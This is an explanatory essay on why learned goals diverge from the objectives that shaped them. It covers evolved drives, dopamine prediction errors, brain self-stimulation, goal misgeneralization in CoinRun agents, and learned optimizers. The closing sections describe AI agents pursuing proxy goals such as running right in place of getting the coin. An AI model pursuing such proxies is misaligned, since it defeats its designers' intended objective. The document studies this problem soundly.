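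Their simulated animal lived on a 6 × 6 grid divided by walls into four rooms, with food in one corner and water in another. Eating relieved its hunger for one time step, and its fitness rose by 1 for each step it wasn't hungry. Water added nothing to fitness, but the animal couldn't eat while thirsty, and after a drink it had a 10% chance of becoming thirsty again at each step. The corners with food and water varied between simulated lives, so the animal had to learn where to go. It did so by Q-learning, a relative of temporal-difference learning that estimates the future reward from each action in each situation.

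Singh and colleagues tried 3,240 reward functions, each over lifetimes of 75,000 steps. The one that led to the highest fitness was not the fitness measure:

| State | Fitness gained | Best reward |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry and thirsty | 0 | −0.05 |
| Hungry, not thirsty | 0 | −0.01 |
| Not hungry, thirsty | 1 | 1.0 |
| Not hungry, not thirsty | 1 | 0.5 |

The important difference is in the first two rows, where a hungry animal gets a slightly higher reward if it isn't thirsty, although its fitness is the same either way. All the rewards that beat the best fitness-based reward penalized thirst like this. The penalty probably helped because the animal could learn that drinking was good before it learned that drinking made eating possible. Fitness peaked at a penalty of 0.04. With much larger penalties, the animal was so eager to avoid thirst that it didn't eat often enough.

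In a second experiment, the food was inside two boxes and escaped unless the animal ate it just as a box was opening. In one version, no food appeared for the first 10,000 steps of a 20,000-step life, so the animal could not gain any fitness in that time. The best of about 54,000 rewards made opening boxes mildly rewarding in itself. An animal with this reward spent the first half of its life opening empty boxes, which looks a lot like play, and it already knew how to open them when the food appeared.

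The extra rewards were useful because the learner was limited. Given unlimited experience, Q-learning would also find the best policy from a reward that matched fitness. Sorg, Singh and Lewis, in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, claim more generally that a well-chosen internal reward can help a limited agent serve its designer's goals. But which reward works best also depends on how the agent learns. Booth, Knox and colleagues, in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, tried 5,196 rewards in a similar hungry-and-thirsty world while varying the learning rate, the discount on later rewards and the learning algorithm. Some rewards that did well in one setup did badly in another, and the rankings of rewards in different setups were largely uncorrelated. If the same is true of animals, two species that learn differently might evolve different drives even in the same habitat.

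These experiments are about which rewards natural selection should favour. They don't show that the simulated animal wanted water, since Q-learning produces only habits, like those of the overtrained rats. Singh and colleagues found their rewards by searching through a list. *Evolution of Rewards for Food and Motor Action* (2024) instead let rewards evolve through simulated births and deaths, and found, for example, that scarcer food led to smaller rewards for moving.

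### Evolving the evaluation and learning the behaviour

Ackley and Littman (1991) did something similar much earlier in *Interactions Between Learning and Evolution*. Their simulated creatures lived on a 100 × 100 grid with plants to eat, carnivores to avoid, and trees to hide in. Each creature inherited two small neural networks. One rated how good the creature's current situation was and stayed fixed for life. The other chose its movements and changed during its life, making an action more likely if the rating improved afterward. Creatures that gathered enough energy reproduced. Their offspring inherited the networks the parents had at birth, with some mutation, but nothing the parents had learned.

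The networks' inputs described nearby objects and the creature's own condition, but not how many offspring it had. Evolution could therefore lead the creatures to rate plants or safety highly, but not fitness itself.

Populations that both evolved and learned tended to survive longest. More surprisingly, populations that learned from unevolved evaluations outlasted populations that evolved but couldn't learn. Ackley and Littman suggested that this was because a good evaluation is easier to come by than good behaviour. Rating nearby plants as good takes only a few suitable weights, but reaching a plant takes the right movement in many different positions.

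For roughly the first 600,000 time steps in one long-lived population, selection mainly preserved the genes for rating plants highly. Later it mainly preserved the genes for approaching plants, and the genes for rating them became freer to change. Once the creatures approached plants by instinct, they had less need to learn this behaviour from a good evaluation. An inherited goal may therefore matter most for behaviour that selection has not yet made automatic.

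### Leaving descendants without aiming at them

There are three good reasons to think fitness is more than a by-product of what animals and people want: biologists who treat animals as fitness-maximizers often predict their behaviour well, humans have become extremely numerous, and many people want children. But an organism can leave many descendants without having that as a goal.

The predictions can be quite accurate. The longer a male dung fly mates with a female, the more of her eggs he fertilizes, but each extra minute adds less and delays his search for another female. In the 1970s Geoffrey Parker calculated that the best compromise was about 41 minutes, and real males took about 36. Even if evolution doesn't maximize fitness in general, it evidently came close here. A fly could do this with something like an inherited timer, without any notion of eggs or paternity. The success of such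 models is therefore good evidence for as-if goals, and Birch thinks most behavioural ecologists are claiming only that.

The biologist Austin Hughes wrote in 1987 that people can read their social environment, work out with reasonable certainty which strategy will maximize their fitness, and adopt it. Researchers often supported such views by showing that people who behaved in a certain way had more children. Among the Yanomamö of the Amazon, for instance, the anthropologist Napoleon Chagnon found that men who had killed had more children than other men of their age. Symons replies that people who step out of the way of trucks probably also have more children than people who don't, which tells us very little about what they were thinking when they stepped aside.

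The AI researcher Jacob Cannell argued in *Evolution Solved Alignment* (2023) that humans are a great success by evolution's measure, citing the growth of the human population. Tooby and Cosmides had already acknowledged that the population grew from about five million to five billion in ten thousand years (it has since passed eight billion). They credited this growth mainly to better food production and medicine, which could hide the effects of many other adaptations that no longer work well.

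The growth was also slower than it sounds. Ten thousand years is about 400 generations, so a thousandfold increase over that time requires growth of only 1.7% per generation, or an average of about 2.03 children per couple surviving to have children of their own. An average of 2 would have kept the population constant. If every couple had raised ten such children, as some Hutterite families nearly did, the same increase would have taken little more than a century. Famine and disease prevented that for most of history, but they don't explain why people who could now raise ten children choose to have two.

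Whether humans count as a success therefore depends on the comparison. They have done extremely well compared with other apes, but poorly compared with what rich societies could now achieve. Selection acts on a somewhat different comparison, between one inherited design and its alternatives, whether or not the species as a whole is growing. A large population also doesn't show that people were trying to produce one.

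Of the goals people pursue, having children is probably the closest to fitness. The desire for children is common and often strong. In a 2025 UN Population Fund survey in 14 countries, almost one in five adults of reproductive age expected not to have the number of children they wanted, and the reason they gave most often was money. But most people who want children want only a few, and many are satisfied with two. Some adopt unrelated children and love them as their own. Someone who wanted as many descendants as possible would not settle for two children or adopt unrelated ones if they could have more of their own.

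Sperm donation lets a man have genetic children without raising them. If men generally pursued fitness, clinics would have far more willing donors than they need. A few donors do seem to want as many children as they can get. In 2023 a Dutch court banned one man from donating to any more prospective parents after he had fathered at least 550 children. So a person can apparently pursue something close to fitness, but this is rare.

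Wanting children for their own sake may become less rare. As long as sex reliably led to children, selection for this desire was weaker. Where contraception is widely available, the people who have large families are increasingly those who want them. If that desire is partly heritable, selection should gradually make it more common.

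## Do animals and people pursue their brain's reward signal?

Fitness is rarely an animal's goal, partly because nothing in its brain tracks how many descendants it has. A reward signal would be easier to pursue, because it occurs inside the brain within seconds of an action. A rat could work to produce this signal and treat food as a means to it. Or it could want the food itself, while the signal only strengthened whatever had led to it. The two rats would usually behave alike because food and the signal normally come together, so the most informative experiments separate the food from the signal.

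### Temporal-difference errors and dopamine

The best-known candidate for such a signal comes from neurons in the midbrain that release the chemical dopamine. Their activity resembles the error in temporal-difference learning,

δ = *r* + γ*V*(*s*′) − *V*(*s*),

which is positive when things turn out better than the learner estimated. Suppose a monkey sees a light and then gets a drop of juice worth 1. Let γ be 0.9, and let each error change the earlier estimate by half the size of the error. At first the monkey expects nothing, so *V*(light) is 0. No further reward follows the juice, so the error when the juice arrives is

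δ = 1 + 0.9 × 0 − 0 = 1,

and *V*(light) rises to 0.5. On the next trial the error is only 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, and *V*(light) rises to 0.75.

After many trials, *V*(light) is close to 1, so the juice causes almost no error. If the light comes on at unpredictable times, the monkey's estimate just beforehand stays near 0, so the light now causes an error of 0 + 0.9 × 1 − 0 = 0.9. If the juice then fails to arrive, the error is 0 − 1 = −1.

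*A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward* (Schultz, Dayan and Montague, 1997) points out that recordings from monkeys fit all three cases. Between 55 and 80% of the dopamine neurons fired a burst when unexpected juice arrived. After several days of training in which a light came before the juice, the burst came at the light instead of the juice. When a monkey made a mistake and got no juice, the neurons' firing dropped below its normal rate just when the juice was due, although nothing happened at that moment.

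Later researchers tested whether these bursts cause learning. If a rat already knows that one cue predicts sugar, it learns little about a second cue added to the first, since no error remains to learn from. Psychologists call this blocking. *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors* (Dudhabhate and Costa, 2026) describes how Elizabeth Steinberg and colleagues overcame blocking in 2013 with optogenetics, a method that makes chosen neurons respond to light. When they used light to trigger the rats' dopamine neurons, the rats did learn about the second cue. Other groups found that briefly silencing the neurons has the same effect as a disappointment.

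Part of the subtraction may be innate. *Reward-learning algorithm hardwired into dopamine circuit* (Mesa, 2026) describes mouse experiments by Naoshige Uchida's team at Harvard. Even in mice that had had no training, stimulating one type of neuron in the striatum, a large structure beneath the cortex, made dopamine neurons fire a burst and then fall quiet. Because the inhibition that quiets them comes slightly late, the dopamine neurons in effect subtract the recent input from the present one.

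### Challenges to the prediction-error account

The simplest version of this account, in which all dopamine neurons broadcast the same number, is probably false. Dopamine neurons that project to different areas behave differently, and some track movement. Prediction errors are clearest in neurons that project to the nucleus accumbens, a part of the striatum. But even there, dopamine rises steadily as an animal approaches a reward it fully expects, when the error should be zero. Theorists can explain this rise by assuming that estimated value climbs more and more steeply near the goal. Dudhabhate and Costa think other findings are harder to reconcile with the account, such as evidence that dopamine helps animals learn that one neutral event follows another, even without a reward.

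A rival theory, which Huijeong Jeong and colleagues proposed in 2022, holds that animals learn by looking back from a reward to what preceded it. *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning* (2026) supports a backward-looking account. It reports that the amount mice learn from each pairing of cue and reward increases in exact proportion to the time between rewards. By this rule, ten pairings in an hour teach as much as a hundred, whereas standard models predict that more pairings teach more.

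*Prospective contingency explains behavior and dopamine signals during associative learning* (2025) favours temporal-difference learning. When experimenters gave mice extra rewards without warning, the mice licked less in response to the original cue, and their dopamine response to it shrank. When a different cue preceded the extra rewards, neither response changed. The backward-looking theory does not predict this difference. Temporal-difference models predict it only if they represent the time between trials in a suitable way, and the freedom to choose that representation makes them harder to refute.

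Dopamine may also affect motivation directly. Berridge and Robinson (1998), in *What is the role of dopamine in reward*, concluded that dopamine makes rewards attractive, an effect they call "wanting", and is not responsible for the pleasure of a reward or for learning about it. The optogenetic experiments make it hard to deny that dopamine plays some part in learning. It could well affect both learning and motivation, as Hennig, Burrell and colleagues (2026) argue in *Phasic dopamine drives conditioned responding beyond its role in learning*.

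Whichever theory is right, a prediction error would be an odd goal, because it disappears once the learner comes to expect the reward. In the textbook theory, the learner maximizes *r*, the reward term in the formula. How the brain arrives at *r* is still unclear, as the neuroscientist Nathaniel Daw told Mesa.

### The puzzle of reward

In textbook reinforcement learning, *r* has two roles. It drives the updates, and its long-run total is what an ideal learner tries to maximize. De Font-Reaulx (2026), in *Evidentialism about Reward*, argues that it is hard to find anything in people that fits both. A signal that drives updates has to be simple enough for genes to build, but what people try to achieve is often complicated. (The AI researcher Alex Turner has argued that the two roles come apart in artificial learners too.)

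One answer is that innate reward and pain signals both train the brain and determine what it pursues. Food, sex and injury trigger these signals, and everything else matters to us only as a means to more reward or less pain. This view fits well with temporal-difference learning, but it implies that a scientist values the truth, and a parent values a child, only for the signals they lead to. It also implies that the best life would be spent pressing a button that triggers the reward signal directly, which AI researchers call wireheading. Most people find such a life unattractive, though they might choose differently after trying the button.

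Juechems and Summerfield (2019), in *Where does value come from?*, start from goals instead. They note that nothing in nature hands an animal a score, as a video game does. The taste of an apple is just another sensation, and the animal has to work out what it is worth. They propose that an animal represents desired states, or setpoints, and that reward is progress toward them:

*R* = *D*(before) − *D*(after),

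where *D* is the distance from the present state to the setpoints. Suppose an animal is 3 units short of water and 4 units short of food. By Pythagoras's theorem, its distance is √(9 + 16) = 5. One unit of water would reduce this to √(4 + 16) ≈ 4.47, for a reward of 0.53. One unit of food would reduce it to √(9 + 9) ≈ 4.24, for a reward of 0.76. So the same amount is worth more when it meets the greater need.

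The theory came from work on bodily needs, such as the paper *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*. Juechems and Summerfield extend it to goals that people acquire, such as becoming a lawyer. They cite an experiment in which people stocked a virtual zoo with lions and elephants and earned money according to whichever animal they had fewer of, so two lions and six elephants earned them two units. Activity in part of the prefrontal cortex tracked how far each choice reduced the imbalance, regardless of the total number of animals. But because balancing the zoo also earned people money, the experiment can't show that balance had become a goal in itself.

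The larger difficulty is explaining where the goals come from. If people adopt goals because the goals are rewarding, and reward is progress toward goals, the explanation is circular. Juechems and Summerfield suggest that people adopt some goals as means to others and pick up some from friends or advertising, but they admit they don't know how people set goals. They also accept that people do some things simply because they like them, such as taking another bite of dessert when full.

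De Font-Reaulx separates the two roles by treating reward signals as evidence about a quantity called basic value, which the mind represents and tries to maximize. The analogy is to vision, where light on the retina informs us about how far away an object is, but our estimate of distance isn't about the retina. On this view, someone who wants a doughnut, then wants it less after reading that it has 600 calories, has revised an estimate of value without any new reward signal. Someone who knows that a pleasant feeling comes from an electrode can discount it, as we discount an optical illusion.

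The mathematics needs little change. Temporal-difference learning can still find the right values if the reward signal is noisy but equals basic value on average. It fails if the signal is systematically misleading, as when sweetness is used as a sign that food is healthy.

It is less clear what basic value is. De Font-Reaulx defines it by its role in the mind, as a quantity that regulates motivation, and says that nothing in the world need correspond to it. A person could organize their life around holiness even if holiness did not exist. But if basic value is just whatever the mind estimates, we need an independent way to tell when an estimate is wrong. Otherwise, an addict's behaviour is consistent with both pursuing the signal and being misled by it.

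### Agents that choose their own goals

Gershman (2025), in *Subjective functions*, offers a possible answer to the question that Juechems and Summerfield leave open. A subjective function is a measure, defined partly by the agent's own state, by which the agent chooses what to aim for. In Gershman's main example, the agent prefers goals that it expects to produce positive prediction errors. For any one goal, the discounted sum of the errors is

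Σ γᵗδₜ = Σ γᵗ*r*ₜ − *V̂*(*s*₀),

because each later estimate appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign and cancels out. Here *V̂*(*s*₀) is the agent's estimate at the start. On average, then, a goal is attractive by the amount *V* − *V̂*, the reward the agent will really get minus the reward it expected.

Suppose someone could earn 0.8 from a puzzle but expects 0.3, so the puzzle's attraction is the difference, 0.5. Once she has mastered the puzzle and expects 0.8, the attraction is 0 and she looks for another. A puzzle that she can't solve and doesn't expect to solve also has an attraction of 0. An agent like this would keep moving on to things it is just becoming able to do.

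Children at play behave somewhat like this. In experiments by Junyi Chu and Laura Schulz, four- and five-year-olds who were told to fetch a pencil usually took one within easy reach, but children invited to make a game of it tended to choose one they had to jump for. All the children walked straight to the box when asked to fetch some stickers, but most followed a spiral marked on the floor when invited to play. Such results fit many theories of play. Gershman acknowledges that the proposal isn't yet a practical algorithm.

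The idea of expecting a pleasant surprise also poses a difficulty, because an agent that could calculate *V* would have no reason to keep the lower estimate *V̂*. Gershman avoids this by assuming that *V̂* changes slowly, so that the agent can foresee an improvement before it has learned it. The proposal also predicts that brain stimulation would never lose its attraction if it produced errors directly, whatever the agent expected. By contrast, an agent can't fool itself by declaring everything rewarding, because it would soon expect the reward and the errors would vanish.

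### Rats that stimulate their own brains

In 1954, James Olds and Peter Milner put electrodes into rats' brains and let the rats switch on the current by pressing a lever. One rat pressed more than 7,500 times in 12 hours. In later experiments, rats crossed electrified grids to reach the lever. In 1965, Aryeh Routtenberg and Janet Lindy let rats press for food or stimulation for one hour a day, which was their only chance to eat. Some rats with electrodes in the hypothalamus pressed for stimulation so much that they starved.

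Rats that keep pressing a lever to stimulate their brain's reward system, even at the expense of the needs that system serves, may not be pursuing the signal. A reward signal strengthens whatever the animal has just done, so a rat with no idea of what pressing achieves would also press more and more. Other details suggest that the rats lacked a stable goal. Olds and Milner's rats soon stopped pressing when the current was off. In later experiments, rats that had been away from the lever often needed a free pulse of current before they would start again, so each pulse may have briefly created the urge for the next.

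An electrode also excites many kinds of neurons. With optogenetics, researchers can stimulate dopamine neurons alone, and rodents work for that too. Christian Lüscher's laboratory in Geneva let mice stimulate their own dopamine neurons, then began shocking them for it. In a study the laboratory published in 2018, about 60% of the mice carried on despite the shocks and the rest largely stopped. The signal is therefore a strong motive, but some mice will give it up to avoid shocks while others with similar genes and the same training will not.

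Rats settle at a rate of pressing that depends on the strength of the stimulation. If stimulation fixed the prediction error δ at 1 on every press, however much the rat already expected, the estimated value of pressing would grow without limit. With an update of one tenth of the error, it would reach 10 after 100 presses and 100 after 1,000. So either the stimulation acts partly as an ordinary reward, which a rat can come to expect, or something in the brain limits the value.

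In 2024, Samuel Millard and colleagues tested what rats represent when they work for dopamine. They stimulated the rats' dopamine neurons either 20 times a second, which is close to a natural prediction error, or 50 times a second. At the lower rate, rats pressed for stimulation when every press delivered it but not when they had to work harder, and cues that predicted the stimulation did not motivate them. At the higher rate, rats worked hard for the stimulation, and a cue for it made them seek it specifically, as a cue for a certain food makes a rat seek that food. So a dopamine burst of about natural strength can teach an animal without becoming something it wants, while an unnaturally strong one can become a goal.

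### People with electrodes

People can say what they are pursuing, though the few cases are old and some are ethically indefensible. In the 1950s the psychiatrist Robert Heath began implanting electrodes in the brains of patients in New Orleans. One man, whom Heath stimulated as part of an attempt to change his homosexuality, pressed the button that delivered the current up to 1,500 times in a session and protested when the researchers disconnected him. An earlier patient also pressed frantically, but he explained that the current made him feel close to an orgasm and he was trying to reach it. He was frustrated that it never came. He was pursuing the orgasm rather than the stimulation itself.

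Russell Portenoy and colleagues reported another case in 1986. Doctors had implanted an electrode in a woman's thalamus, a relay station deep in the brain, to treat chronic pain. The stimulation also produced erotic sensations. She eventually stimulated herself all day, neglected her family and her hygiene, and developed a sore on the finger she used to turn the device's dial. Several times she begged her family to limit her access to the device, and each time she soon demanded it back.

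She knew that the device acted on her brain, and she went to great lengths to use it. That is closer to pursuing a reward signal than anything we can infer from a rat, although she may have wanted the sensations or the pain relief rather than the signal itself. Her requests to her family show that she also had other goals, which could still guide her actions when the urge was weaker. De Font-Reaulx could say that she recognized the illusion but couldn't make it go away. Someone who thinks that innate reward is the only target would have to explain why she ever wanted to give up the device.

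### A cue for a disgusting taste

In self-stimulation, the reward signal occurs without its usual cause. *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"* (Robinson and Berridge, 2013) reports an experiment that changed an outcome's value to an animal before the animal could learn about the change.

Twelve rats went through at least 50 trials in which a metal lever came out of the wall with a sound, and then a tube squirted salt water into the rat's mouth. The water was three times as salty as the sea, and the rats found it disgusting. They learned to turn away from the lever, and some pressed themselves against the opposite wall. A second lever was followed by sugar water, and the rats approached and nibbled it. A third lever was followed by nothing.

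The researchers then injected the rats with two drugs that make the body act as if it is short of sodium, a state these rats had never been in. The next day, the researchers presented the levers without any salt or sugar. The first time the salt lever appeared, the rats went to it within seconds, then sniffed and gnawed it. They pressed it over 1,000% more than on any earlier day. Their behaviour toward the other two levers didn't change. A few days later, when their sodium was back to normal, the attraction had largely gone, although they hadn't tasted the strong salt water again.

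A learner that relied on stored values could not do this, because every experience had given the lever a negative value. Robinson and Berridge explain the change with a model in which the brain immediately adjusts the learned reward, replacing *r* with *r* + log κ, where κ reflects the body's current state. In the normal state κ is 1, so log κ is 0 and the reward stays the same. If *r* is −1 and κ rises to 7.4, whose natural logarithm is about 2, the result is about +1. The addition matters because multiplying a negative value by a positive number could never make it positive. The change in κ must be specific to salt, since a general increase would have made the sugar lever more attractive as well.

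The reward signal depends on the body's state in a similar way. *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* reports that activity in rats' dopamine neurons normally fell when the rats tasted salt. When the rats were depleted of sodium, the taste of salt made it rise instead, to higher peaks than sugar did.

The experiment shows that the cue became attractive because of its link to a salty taste. It doesn't show that the rats chose an action in order to get salt, because they were gnawing a piece of metal, and in training the salt had come whether or not they touched it. Robinson and Berridge mention studies in which sodium-deprived rats failed to choose actions that would have produced salt until they had tasted salt while deprived. In at least one other study, though, deprived rats did press a lever more if it had produced salt before.

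### A learning part and a steering part

In *Incentive Learning vs Dead Sea Salt Experiment*, Byrnes (2024) contrasts the salt study with an experiment by Anthony Dickinson and Bernard Balleine. Hungry rats learned that a lever gave them sugar water and a chain gave them food pellets. The experimenters then tested the rats when they were thirsty but not hungry, with both devices disconnected. The rats pressed the lever no more than they pulled the chain. They preferred the lever only if they had previously drunk sugar water while thirsty. Why would rats need experience to know that a drink is good when they are thirsty, but not to know that salt is good when they are short of sodium?

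Byrnes explains this by dividing the brain into two parts. The learning part, which includes the cortex and the striatum, builds up an understanding of the world during life. The steering part, in the hypothalamus and brainstem, consists of genetically specified circuits and supplies the innate signals. The steering part has no representation of a lever. Its only information about the future comes from the learning part's predictions. Some of these are specific, such as a prediction that salt is about to reach the tongue. Another is a general estimate, learned from past signals, of how well things are going.

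In the salt study, the learning part made the same specific prediction before and after the injections, that salt was coming. An innate circuit turned that prediction into a bad signal when the body had enough sodium and a good one when it didn't. In the thirst study, Byrnes suggests, the specific prediction of a drink never reached the steering part, because a rat that pressed the lever still had to walk to a dispenser and open a flap. The rats therefore had only the general estimate, and nothing in their past had trained that estimate to be higher for sugar water when they were thirsty.

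Some independent evidence suggests that delay matters in this way. In Balleine's 1992 study, rats that had learned to press for food while hungry kept pressing when full but rarely went on to open the flap. Dickinson had a similar experience in Sicily, where he ate watermelon, drank too much wine and was sick. The next morning he set off happily in search of more watermelon, and felt nauseous only when he got close to the stalls.

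One could test Byrnes's account by adding a gap of several seconds between the salt lever and the salt during training. If he is right, the sudden attraction should become much weaker. For now, the account is an interpretation that fits known results, and Byrnes presents it as one. It offers a plausible answer to the puzzle of reward. The steering part supplies the signal, and the learning part comes to value thoughts similar to those that have occurred with the signal, which are mostly about food, friends or being warm. A person can also come to want the signal itself, but only after forming some idea of it, and that idea has to become attractive in the same way as any other.

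### A learning algorithm that dopamine trains

The learning part may contain more than one learner. In 2018 Jane Wang and colleagues, mostly at the AI company DeepMind, proposed that dopamine trains the prefrontal cortex until it has its own learning algorithm. Their model was a recurrent network, whose activity feeds back into it, letting it carry information from one moment to the next. At each step it received an observation, its last action and the last reward. A temporal-difference method adjusted its weights as it practised many related tasks. After the researchers froze the weights, the network could still learn new tasks of the same sort.

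One of these tasks came from experiments that Harry Harlow published in 1949. A monkey chose between two unfamiliar objects, one of which always hid food. After six trials Harlow brought out a new pair. A monkey that had been through hundreds of pairs could only guess on the first trial but was nearly always right from the second trial on. Wang's network learned to do the same. Since its weights no longer changed, it had to use its activity to keep track of the correct object.

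Dopamine slowly changes the connections between neurons, and the resulting network quickly adapts to the current task. Ryoma Hattori and colleagues found evidence for both kinds of learning in mice in 2023. Blocking changes to connections in the orbitofrontal cortex, part of the prefrontal cortex, prevented the mice from getting better at a choice task over many days. The same treatment didn't stop experienced mice from adjusting their choices from trial to trial, but shutting down the area's activity impaired those adjustments.

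Reward no longer changes the weights in Wang's frozen network, but the network can still use it to identify the correct object. This is close to de Font-Reaulx's idea of reward as evidence. Using reward this way doesn't imply that the network wants reward, or anything else. It could succeed on Harlow's task by repeating a choice that was rewarded and otherwise switching, and that policy doesn't represent a goal.

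### Signal, world or neither

The best evidence that an animal can pursue the signal comes from Millard's rats, which treated strong dopamine stimulation as a particular outcome worth working for, and from the woman who kept demanding her stimulator back. Fast pressing and pressing despite shocks aren't enough to show pursuit, because a strong habit would produce both. Several findings don't show pursuit of either the signal or anything in the world. In the blocking experiments, dopamine taught rats about a cue, and in the salt study a cue became attractive, but neither result required the rats to choose an action for the sake of an outcome.

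It is harder than it may seem to show that an animal pursues things in the world rather than its brain's reward signal. A rat that presses a lever less for a food it has just eaten is pursuing something specific, but that may not be the food. Dudhabhate and Costa mention that making a food less attractive immediately reduces the dopamine response to it, so a rat that wanted only the signal would press less too. Devaluing the food can therefore show that the rat is pursuing a goal rather than acting out of habit, but not whether the goal is the food or the signal.

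People sometimes pursue goals whose achievement can't produce any reward signal in their brains. They write wills and buy life insurance to bring about events that will happen after their deaths. The thought of those events may be comforting, and so rewarding now, but that comfort doesn't seem to be their goal. If it were, a convincing forgery of the insurance policy would serve them just as well, and hardly anyone who wanted to provide for their children would knowingly choose the forgery.

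## How does training produce goals that differ from its objective?

Training adjusts a network according to what it did and how well that scored. The reason the network did it doesn't enter the calculation. In reinforcement learning, a typical update has three steps:

1. The network receives an observation, and its internal computations give each possible action a probability.
2. The training program picks an action using those probabilities, and sooner or later a reward follows.
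3. If the reward was better than expected, the program changes every weight slightly in the direction that makes that action more likely in that situation. If it was worse, the change goes the other way.

The third step strengthens whatever computations contributed to a successful action. If a game-playing network moved right partly because it detected a coin there and partly because it tends to move right anyway, the reward strengthens both its tendency to move toward coins and its tendency to move right.

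Two weights are enough to show what follows from this. Suppose a network has to go left or right at a fork, and goes right with probability

*p* = 1/(1 + e^(−*s*)), where *s* = *u* + *c*·*d*.

Here *d* is 1 if a coin is on the right and −1 if it is on the left. The weight *u* is a tendency to go right wherever the coin is, and *c* is a tendency to go toward the coin. Reaching the coin earns 1 and missing it earns 0.

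If the coin is always on the right in training, the expected reward is *p*, and its slope is *p*(1 − *p*) with respect to each weight, so both weights always change by the same amount. If both start at 0, they reach 2, and the network goes right 98% of the time. If *u* starts at 1 and *c* at 0, they reach 2.5 and 1.5, and the network still goes right 98% of the time. The two networks have the same expected reward, so training does not favour either one. But when the coin is on the left, the first network goes right 50% of the time and the second 73%, only because their starting weights were different.

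Some features also start with an advantage. If the input for "right" is twice as strong as the input for the coin, its contribution to *s* grows four times as fast. Both contributions start at zero and reach 3.2 and 0.8, so the network goes right about 92% of the time when the coin is on the left. The order of training also matters. If earlier training has already raised *u* to 4, the slope is 0.018, compared with 0.25 when both weights are 0, so *c* grows about 14 times more slowly. This resembles blocking in rats, which learn little about a second cue when the first already predicts the sugar.

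Neither weight is a goal that the network pursues, since this network doesn't represent any outcome. But a larger network might contain a computation that represents an outcome and plans how to reach it, and training would strengthen that computation in the same way.

### A coin that moved

The best-known demonstration is in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021), which used CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character starts at the left end of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to a coin. The coin is worth 10 points, and nothing else scores. During training, the coin was always at the right end.

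When the researchers put the coin somewhere else, the agent still avoided the obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. It missed the coin less often than an agent that couldn't see it would have, so the coin may have influenced it slightly.

"Reach the end wall" would have explained this behaviour as well as "go right", so the researchers made the wall permeable to separate the two. The agent reached the wall 114 times and ran through it every time. The agent's critic, the part that estimates future reward and helps train the policy, gave its highest estimates just before the wall, and these estimates did not clearly change when a coin was visible. The policy and the critic had learned different proxies for the coin.

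Langosco and colleagues also trained agents with the coin placed randomly in a small share of the levels. Doing this in just 2% of levels greatly improved the agents' behaviour when the coin moved, although it hardly changes the average reward for pursuing either goal. An agent that always gets the coin averages 10 points. An agent that always runs right gets 10 points in 98% of levels, plus points for any coins it bumps into in the rest, so it averages at least 0.98 × 10 = 9.8. The difference is at most 0.2 points, or 0.1 if the agent hits half of the randomly placed coins by accident.

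The fork network suggests why such a small difference can be enough. When the coin is on the right, *u* and *c* rise by the same amount, so the gap between them doesn't change. When the coin is on the left, *c* rises and *u* falls. Even if these cases are rare, they can decide the outcome, because no other case moves the gap in the opposite direction.

How much variety an agent needs in training depends on the task. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the CoinRun experiment and found that spreading the coins over the last fifth of each level during training was enough for the agent to find coins anywhere. But when Langosco and colleagues trained agents in mazes with cheese near the top-right corner, the agents kept using location as a proxy for the cheese until the region where it could appear was quite large.

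Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) proved a general version of the problem in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*. Suppose rewards run from 0 to 1, a share α of training levels distinguishes the intended goal from a proxy, and training stops at any policy whose average reward is within ε of the best possible. If α is no larger than ε, training can stop at a policy that pursues the proxy. With 2% of levels randomized, training that stops at 98% of the possible reward might therefore produce an agent that pursues the proxy of running right.

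One remedy is to choose training levels by regret, the gap between the agent's reward and the best policy's reward on the same level. For an agent that ignores the coin, regret is close to zero on most levels but can be the full 10 points when the coin is not in its usual place, so the method keeps finding such levels. In experiments it was more robust than ordinary training, though it sometimes failed. It also requires that such levels are available before deployment and that their rewards are correct. *CoinRun* (2023) relaxes the second requirement, reporting that an agent generalized to pursuing the coin after it kept learning on levels with moved coins, without reward information from those levels.

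### Salience and the order of training

When training doesn't distinguish between two goals, it is hard to predict which one the learner will pursue. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line, then let it choose between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89% of the time, so colour mattered more than shape.

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, found the opposite tendency in similar mazes, with shape usually mattering more than colour. They trained 108 agents to reach objects such as a red cross or a black ring, some with one target and others with two in succession. They then had each agent choose between two objects, across 276 different pairs. Crosses had the strongest effect on these choices. Even in simple mazes, one can't assume that networks generally prefer colour or shape.

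Agents kept valuing features of the first target after training on the second, even when the second lacked them. If the two targets shared a feature, agents valued that feature more and learned less about the second target's new features. Reversing the order of the two training stages could significantly change an agent's final preferences.

Brown and Young could predict many of these preferences with a model much like the fork network. A few numbers in the model represent how much an agent values each feature, and gradient ascent adjusts them on a simplified version of the training task. This is encouraging for forecasting goals from training, though the researchers knew in advance which features could matter.

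### Learned optimizers

A more capable system might choose its actions by comparing possible plans. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) calls a trained system a *learned optimizer*, or mesa-optimizer, if it searches for actions or plans that score well on some criterion represented inside it. The training process, which searches for good weights, is the *base optimizer*. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it isn't an optimizer, because its designers did all the searching.

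Hubinger and colleagues summarize the relationship in two lines:

θ* = argmax over θ of E[*O*_base(π_θ)]

π_θ = argmax over π of E[*O*_mesa(π | θ)]

Training picks the weights θ whose policy π_θ scores best on the base objective. If those weights implement an optimizer, it picks the policy that scores best on its own criterion, *O*_mesa, which affects training only through the behaviour it leads to. Suppose pressing a button always turns on a lamp ten seconds later, and the reward depends on the lamp. The delay shows that the reward comes from the lamp, but a network whose goal is to press the button will press it as often as one whose goal is light, and earn the same reward.

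A learned optimizer is *proxy aligned* if it scores well in training because its own objective correlates with the base objective there. A robot whose goal is to collect dust in its vacuum cleaner will clean a house until it finds a potted plant and starts vacuuming up the soil. Unlike the earlier robot, which earned a point per gram of dust, this one could have been trained with a reward that correctly measured clean floors.

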